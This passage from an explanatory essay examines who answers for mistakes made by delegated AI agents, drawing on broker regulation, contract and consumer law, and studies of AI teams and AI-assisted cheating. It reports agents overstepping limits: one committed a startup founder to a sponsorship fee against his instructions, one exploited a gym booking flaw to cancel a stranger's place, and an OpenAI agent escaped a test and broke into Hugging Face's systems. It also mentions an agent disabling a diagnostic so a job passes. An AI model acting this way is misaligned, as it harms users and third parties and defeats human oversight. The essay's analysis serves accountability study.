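The first is to publish results. American trading rules already required a good deal of disclosure during these experiments, but not the information customers needed. Wholesalers reported their prices averaged over all brokers and omitted orders of fewer than 100 shares. Brokers reported where they sent orders but not what prices they got. The SEC has since required larger brokers to report on prices too, and to publish a summary. The SEC's *Extension of Compliance Date for Disclosure of Order Execution Information* (2025) moved the deadline from December 2025 to August 2026, so the experiments can't show how brokers will respond.

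The four unresponsive brokers give reason to doubt that publication would help. They could already see what each wholesaler charged their own customers, and they did little about it. Few customers will change brokers over 39 cents, so publication would have to work through someone else, such as a regulator, a competitor or a journalist.

The figures also have to account for differences between customers. Robinhood took more care over routing than Fidelity did, yet its customers paid more, perhaps because their orders were harder to fill at a profit. Similarly, a booking agent whose users mostly travel at short notice would look expensive next to one whose users plan ahead. Huang and colleagues asked the SEC for results from each pair of broker and wholesaler, which would separate the effect of a broker's actions from the effect of its mix of customers, but the amended rule doesn't require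 them.

Aspects of a service that performance figures leave out may get worse. In another version of Huang and colleagues' model, a broker judges wholesalers mainly on large orders. The wholesalers cut their prices on those orders and charge more for small ones to make up the difference. If a ranking of booking agents counted room rates but not cancellation terms, agents would have a similar reason to book cheap rooms that users can't cancel.

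Parallel test orders avoid relying on a company's own figures. Schwarz and colleagues ran such a test and lost about $23,000 of their own money on the trades. Testing a booking agent should cost far less, because testers can search without booking a room. Suppose one agent pays £4 a night more than another on average, but the difference on any one search has a standard deviation of £20. About 200 paired searches, which a consumer group could run in a day, would give an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Allouah and colleagues propose public dashboards showing how strongly each agent responds to position, price and endorsements. These would need frequent updates, because a new release can change an agent's responses considerably.

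External tests show that an agent overpays but not why. An independent auditor with access to the company's records could read the agent's instructions and see who pays commission. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, shoppers found it almost impossible to detect the chatbot that hid its aims, but anyone who read its instructions would have identified it at once. However, reading the instructions would not reveal a problem with an agent that simply takes the first offer, so auditors would also need test results.

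The last remedy is a *duty of loyalty*, a legal obligation to put the principal's interests ahead of the agent's own. Stockbrokers have a related duty called *best execution*. According to *Customer Order Handling*, from the industry regulator FINRA, a broker must use reasonable diligence to get its customer the best price it can under current market conditions. FINRA also expects brokers that don't check each order to review their results regularly. If they find important differences between wholesalers, they must change their routing or justify keeping it.

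This duty was in force throughout the experiments, yet four of the six brokers hardly changed their routing for small orders. Enforcement may help. The trading platform Tastytrade agreed to pay $850,000 to settle claims that it had failed to review its customers' prices properly, according to Law360's *FINRA Fines Tastytrade Over Best Execution Rule Compliance*. Robinhood was the most responsive broker in Huang and colleagues' study, and they suggest that one reason may be its 2020 settlement, which required it to hire an independent consultant. When Robinhood added a new wholesaler in early 2022, the existing ones cut their charges by 14% on average. But this is one company, and nobody ran the same experiment on it before the settlement.

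A duty of loyalty alone would be too narrow for AI agents. It would forbid an agent's maker from favouring a hotel chain that pays commission, but a loyal agent can still take the first offer it gets. The maker would also need a duty of diligence, which would include regularly comparing what its agent pays with what others pay for the same thing. Even that could go wrong if the rule were too mechanical, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear whether more active routing by every broker would improve prices or worsen them. FINRA is now reconsidering its guidance on brokers' duty of best execution, and Mondaq's *FINRA Requests Industry Input On The Future Of Best Execution* (2026) reports that its questions to brokers include what generative AI means for that duty.

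## Who answers for a delegated decision

A duty of diligence helps only if it binds a party that can explain what went wrong and pay for it. The argument's fifth premise is that people can find such a party when an agent makes a mistake. But sometimes they find nobody, or hold someone responsible who could have done little to prevent the mistake.

### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

The philosopher Andreas Matthias noted in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people normally answer for a machine if they could control it and knew enough about how it would behave. If a lift injures someone because the operator ignored the manual, the operator is at fault. If the operator followed the manual, the manufacturer probably is. Matthias argued that neither the operator nor the manufacturer can fully predict a machine that learns from experience, so it would be unjust to blame either. He thought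 society would have to give up such machines or live with a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be blamed.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had little control over a technology takes the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish's examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected.

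Ruth could be blamed for clicking "approve" on a booking for the wrong week, because her firm could say that a person had checked it. But Anthropic's testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands, so most people in Ruth's position might have approved the booking too. To judge whether the blame is fair, the firm could ask whether a competent colleague with the same screen and time would have stopped the booking. If not, disciplining Ruth would leave the cause in place for the next approver.

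Matthias was mainly concerned with who deserves blame. A court can order a firm to pay a hotel £540 without deciding that anyone is to blame, so the law can compensate a victim even if nobody can fairly be held morally responsible.

### The Davos fee

One evening in January 2026, Sebastian Heyneman, who runs a small startup in San Francisco, asked an agent to arrange for him to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it found and texted people connected with the event and negotiated with a businessman in Switzerland. By morning, it had agreed, against his instructions, to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship, according to The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. Heyneman couldn't pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 just to attend.

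Andrew Lee founded the company behind the agent, Tasklet. He told CBS News, for *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*, that such problems can arise when a user gives an agent conflicting instructions. If that happened here, Heyneman would be at least partly at fault. Neither report quotes his instructions, so outsiders can't judge whether they conflicted.

Heyneman could not have predicted a sponsorship deal, but both he and Lee's company could have predicted that an agent with permission to negotiate might agree to something he didn't want, so there is not much of a responsibility gap here. Lee recommends letting a bot draft any number of emails but not send any without checking with the user, and a tool can enforce that rule by default.

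Elish's idea fits somewhat better, because Heyneman alone seems to have borne the cost of a deal his agent made while he slept. But he had chosen the agent, the task and the time, while an employee whose manager tells her to supervise an agent has chosen none of these.

### The gym waiting list

In the gym case, the person harmed was a stranger to the user. The user, whom reports identify only as Andrew, works for an Australian company that sells AI products and was trying out OpenClaw, running on Anthropic's Claude. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*, the agent first told him that it had booked a popular class months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth in the queue for a second class, and the agent discovered that the booking system didn't check whether a cancellation came from the person who held the place.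 It tested this on the person at the front of the queue, and the cancellation went through.

The agent then told Andrew that he had moved from fourth to third, in a message quoted in Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*. Andrew asked the agent to put the other person back, but it couldn't.

Reports differ on what Andrew asked for. In Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), he asked the agent to move him up the list. In IBTimes UK's account, he asked whether he could move up. If the second version is right, he had not delegated any action.

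Engadget asks how Andrew could have been more careful, since nobody thinks to request a gym class "without hacking anything". This is a good defence of his first request. But by his second, he knew the agent had got round one of the gym's limits, so he had reason to make it ask before acting.

At least four parties had some control over the outcome.

| Party | What it controlled |
|---|---|
| Andrew | The goal, the agent's access and whether it had to ask first |
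| Anthropic | How the model treats other people's bookings |
| OpenClaw's developers | The software through which the model acts, and its default permissions |
| The booking system's supplier | Whether one member could cancel another's place |

None of them could have foreseen this particular cancellation, but they could have foreseen something like it. Australia's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), noted that it had already warned of *specification gaming*, in which an agent achieves its goal through a loophole its user would not want. Matthias's argument is therefore weaker here than it first appears, because people often answer for a kind of harm they could have expected, even if they couldn't have predicted the details.

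In practice, each of the four parties can still blame the other three, and nothing in the reports suggests that anyone told the stranger why the place had disappeared. Criminal law may not help either. According to IBTimes UK, the three Australian offences that might apply all require proof that a person knew the access or change was unauthorised. Andrew apparently learned of the cancellation afterwards, and nobody can prosecute the agent. IBTimes UK found no reports of charges.

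### Contracts that agents make

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that nearly every U.S. state has adopted, settled part of the problem long before these agents existed. Section 14, as it appears in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Automated Transactions*, lets two parties' electronic agents form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. A company therefore can't avoid being bound by an order just because none of its staff read it.

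The drafters had simple programs in mind, such as one that reorders stock when a warehouse runs low. They regarded such a program as a tool, so its orders count as the orders of whoever uses it. They also expected that programs might one day learn and act more independently, and left it to the courts to adapt the rules.

Section 14 of UETA settles whether agents can make a contract but leaves the terms to ordinary contract law. Section 10 has a rule about mistakes. If an American traveller types the wrong week into a hotel's automated booking page and has no chance to correct it, she can get out of the contract if she tells the hotel promptly, returns anything she received and hasn't benefited from the booking. The rule covers errors that an individual makes when dealing with someone else's machine. If her own agent enters the wrong week, she probably has to rely on the general law of mistake,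 which is harder to satisfy. She might have to show, for instance, that the hotel had reason to know the dates were wrong.

The section 10 rule does not apply to a traveller who is shown a confirmation page, because the page gives her a chance to catch the error. An agent gets the same chance, but if it has misread the client's email, it will probably confirm the same wrong dates.

Neither report on the Davos case mentions a lawsuit, so the case doesn't show whether the agent had bound Heyneman to the sponsorship. It does show that the other side can have leverage without going to court, since the organisers could keep him out of the event whether or not they could have enforced the fee.

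### When the agent belongs to a business

The law is clearest when a business uses an agent to deal with its customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after he travelled. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow this. A tribunal in British Columbia understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind courts, but few businesses are likely to try the argument again.

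The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) took the same position in March 2026. It says a retailer is responsible for its AI agent even if another company designed it, according to Downes's article for the consumer organisation Which?, *I'm a consumer rights expert, here's what you should know*. The retailer could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. An agent that compares deals must disclose how it ranks them and any links with suppliers, which would expose some of the commissions that a duty of loyalty addresses.

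This protects Ruth when she books a family holiday. It does much less for her when she books the Lisbon trip, because consumer law generally covers people buying for themselves, not for a business.

There are good reasons to hold the business to account. It chose the agent, can change or withdraw it, and has money. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, adds another reason, that an agent lacks a human operator's motive to take care before acting. The operator knows she may lose her job over a bad decision. Engineers can retrain or shut down an agent, but it has no career to protect, and the consequences fall on the people and organisations around it. DeBardeleben accepts that making those organisations liable is a large part of the answer. But liability will matter only after the harm unless it leads them to install controls and keep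 evidence before the agent acts.

DeBardeleben doubts that agents would be safer if designers gave them a stake of their own. An agent with a strong interest in keeping its authority might hide its errors or resist being shut down.

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as refusing a loan. An organisation may make these decisions only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the result and demand that a human intervene.

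A firm can't always avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve". In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The UK relaxed its version of the rule in 2025. Article 22 protects the person the decision is about, so it would help a job applicant rejected by a firm's agent, but not Ruth if her own agent chose a bad hotel. A place in a gym class is probably too minor to qualify.

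### When the user's own agent makes the mistake

The law is much less clear about errors by an agent working for the buyer. Payment rules mostly deal with theft. Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, and the bank usually has to refund an unauthorised one. If a thief uses Ruth's card details to book a room, she should get the money back. If her agent pays £540 for the wrong week, it has used access that Ruth gave it, and the payment has gone through as the agent instructed. The bank can reasonably say that she authorised the payment and that her complaint is about the room.

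American rules on bank transfers have a similar difficulty. If a customer gives someone her card or login, the transfers that person makes don't count as unauthorised until she tells the bank to stop them. The rule was written with relatives and employees in mind. A bank could argue that it also covers automated agents, and a customer could reply that it covers only people.

Downes writes that fully autonomous shopping agents are not readily available in the UK, largely because payment rules require "active consent" at the point of sale. The law therefore preserves a human decision point. A payment mandate signed in advance is a kind of consent, but it covers a range of possible purchases, and it isn't clear how specific consent must be.

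Other protections apply only if the seller is at fault. Section 75 of the UK's Consumer Credit Act lets people claim against their credit card company for purchases between £100 and £30,000 if the seller breaks the contract or misrepresents what it is selling. A hotel that supplies exactly the room an agent ordered has done neither. Downes adds that nobody yet knows whether Section 75 or chargeback, the card networks' own refund process, covers purchases made within an AI platform. It is also unclear who is responsible if ChatGPT or Gemini sends a shopper to a fraudulent retailer.

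American Express's promise to cover cardholders for certain errors by agents would fill part of this gap. According to CBS News, it applies to purchases through specified agents, whose identity American Express verifies. If the company has to pay for an agent's mistakes, it has a reason to refuse unreliable agents, which an individual cardholder can't easily identify. But it also has a reason to define "error" narrowly, and it can withdraw the promise. The promise wouldn't have helped in either of the cases above, because the Davos organisers wanted a sponsorship fee that nobody had yet charged to a card, and the stranger at the gym had bought nothing from the agent.

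For now, Ruth's firm would probably have to pay for the wrong week and then try to recover the money from the agent's maker. Its success would depend on the maker's terms of service and on proof that the agent, not Ruth's request, caused the error. The fifth premise therefore holds fairly well for customers of a business that uses an agent. It is much weaker for people whose own agents make mistakes, and weakest for strangers, who may not know that an agent was involved.

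### Chains of agents

Responsibility becomes harder to trace when one agent passes work to another. Ruth might ask her agent for a hotel near the client. Her agent requests a room in central Lisbon from a travel site's agent, which then requests the best available rate from a hotel chain's agent. That rate is non-refundable. Each request is acceptable by itself and no agent breaks a rule, but Ruth gets a room she didn't want.

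Tomašev and colleagues borrow a term from research on organisations, the *zone of indifference*, for the range of instructions that someone carries out without thinking critically about them. For a current AI model, this includes almost anything its safety filters and instructions don't forbid. As a delegation chain gets longer, a small misunderstanding can pass from agent to agent all the way along it, because each one acts as "an unthinking router". Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question some requests that are technically safe but don't quite fit the context.

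Adding agents also adds chances to catch an error, but only if each one looks for errors. Suppose an agent working alone misses a wrong date 40% of the time. If three agents each check that carefully and independently, all three miss it only 6% of the time. If each relies on the others and misses it 80% of the time, all three miss it 51% of the time, more often than one agent working alone.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found evidence of this kind of neglect, which psychologists call *diffusion of responsibility*. They had AI agents build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sometimes one agent did all the work, and sometimes a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000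 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. The agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice, because treating 27 of the 28 sepsis cases among the 100 test patients, the minimum needed to reach 95%, would bring the average to at least $1,445.

Teams of agents sacrificed more safety than single agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. A firm therefore can't predict how a team will behave from a test of one agent, or even from a test of the same team on other work.

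Srinivasan and colleagues then used a language model to identify where the teams had gone wrong from the agents' transcripts. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to discover that it would harm patients, and to try to fix the problem if they discovered it. Across all five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 24 percentage points higher for single agents than for teams. The difference fell to 4 points when the researchers accounted for testing, discovery and attempted fixes.

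The teams did little better when agents reviewed one another's work, or when every programmer was told that it was personally responsible for safety. Teams with one programmer named as safety lead and allowed to change any file caught 26 percentage points more cases than ordinary teams, although the results varied by model. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager, for a gain of 32 points.

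All five models were from Anthropic, which also employs two of the researchers. The model that labelled the transcripts had access to each program's results, which could have influenced how it judged the agents. In the news task, neglect consistently explained the gap for only one model. The success of the safety lead is better evidence than the labels, because the researchers changed the team and measured the result directly.

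A safety lead that is an agent can take on responsibility but not accountability, so a firm still needs to name a person.

Naming a lead also works only if someone has authority over the whole team. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations share a set of rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. In the last two, some failures arise between organisations, where no single organisation's controls can reach them. Ruth's firm can name a lead for its own agents but not for the travel site's or the hotel's. Andrew's agent dealt with the gym in the third situation, and the gym had not agreed to anything.

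### Using a machine to cheat

Unclear responsibility can also benefit the principal. If an agent decides how to reach her goal, she can gain from misconduct that she never had to request. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people take advantage of this.

In the first study, 597 people saw the results of ten die rolls and earned as many cents for each roll as the number reported. Honest reports earned 35 cents in total, and reporting a 6 every time earned 60. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others delegated the reports to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways. In a second study, 801 people chose whether to delegate, and the results were very similar among those who did.

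| How people reported the rolls | Honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People cheated more when they could leave the details to the machine. Someone who writes "if the die roll is 2, report 6" can see that she is asking for a lie, but if she only turns a dial towards profit, she can tell herself that she just expressed a preference.

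The design exaggerates the contrast somewhat. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so random choices would have counted as honest 14% of the time, about as often as the participants' actual choices. Köbis and colleagues found the same overall pattern when they measured how much people inflated their totals, though random choices on a dial would inflate totals too. The drop from 95% to 75%, which the researchers hadn't expected, doesn't have this weakness, because people had to write each false report into the rules.

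In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for an AI model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, at about the same rate for humans and machines. When asked to cheat fully, about half of the human agents refused, even though refusing cost them money. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98% of such requests, and Llama 3.3 obeyed 79%. In a fourth study, people could under-report their earnings to avoid a tax that went to the Red Cross. The models were more reluctant here, but they still obeyed about 60% of requests for full cheating, far more than the human agents did.

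General warnings against dishonesty had little effect on most of the models. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, placed at the end of the user's message. This is hard to apply widely, because someone has to write a ban for each task. Newer models may refuse more often, but the findings about what people ask for don't depend on the model.

The sums were tiny and nobody risked punishment, but the results suggest that a vague goal can give people an excuse as well as save them the effort of giving instructions. If a sales director tells an agent to hit a target and the agent misleads customers, she can say she never asked for that. A standing rule makes this excuse harder to use because it records what she asked for. Companies could also keep the option of doing a task by hand. After both doing the task and delegating it, 74% of participants in the third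 and fourth studies said they would rather do it themselves in future.

### Logs, receipts and named owners

To decide who should answer for a mistake, someone first has to find out what happened. Three kinds of record can help.

| Record | What an investigator can reconstruct | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Action log | What the agent read and did, in order | What the user meant, and whether anyone was watching |
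| Signed receipt | What the buyer authorised, and what the seller supplied at what price | Why the agent chose it, and what it rejected |
| Named owner | Who set the agent's permissions and has to explain the result | What the agent did |

Suppose the firm investigates the £540 booking. The receipt shows that Ruth signed a payment mandate for 16 March, so if the firm had only the receipt, it would probably blame her. The log shows that the agent had read an email from the client proposing 9 March and then drafted the mandate with the wrong date. With both records, the firm can see that the agent made the error and Ruth missed it, and it can ask whether the approval screen showed her the client's email.

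The agent should not write the only log. In DeBardeleben's example, an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation might get the job to finish by switching off the diagnostic that shows what is wrong. DeBardeleben recommends that the process that proposes an action not be the only one that approves and audits it. For the Lisbon trip, the hotel's receipt and the bank's statement are better evidence than the agent's messages.

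Even an excellent log doesn't stop anything by itself. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions over several days, DeBardeleben reports. This helped show what had happened, but it came after the intrusion. At 20 seconds per action, one person would need about 98 hours to read the list. Knight Capital's internal emails about its router also stopped nothing. A log provides oversight only if someone reads it, or a program raises an alarm, in time for a person to act.

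A firm can make reading practical by taking samples. Suppose Ruth's agent handles 300 bookings and invoices a month and gets 5% of them wrong. Reading a random sample of 20 takes 40 minutes a month, at two minutes each, and has about a 65% chance of including at least one error. Over three months, the chance rises to about 96%. Sampling is poor at finding rare errors. If only one of the 300 is wrong, a sample of 20 will include it about 7% of the time. According to Downes, the CMA similarly suggests that if a retailer's agent handles returns, someone with suitable experience should regularly review its exchanges with customers.

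The person who reads the sample should know the work and be able to change the agent. A named owner needs the power to change its permissions and switch it off, and time to read what it has done. If she lacks these, the firm has already put her in a moral crumple zone, where she will be blamed for failures she had little power to prevent. If Ruth's director chose the agent and allowed it to make non-refundable bookings, the £540 should come out of the director's budget, not Ruth's.
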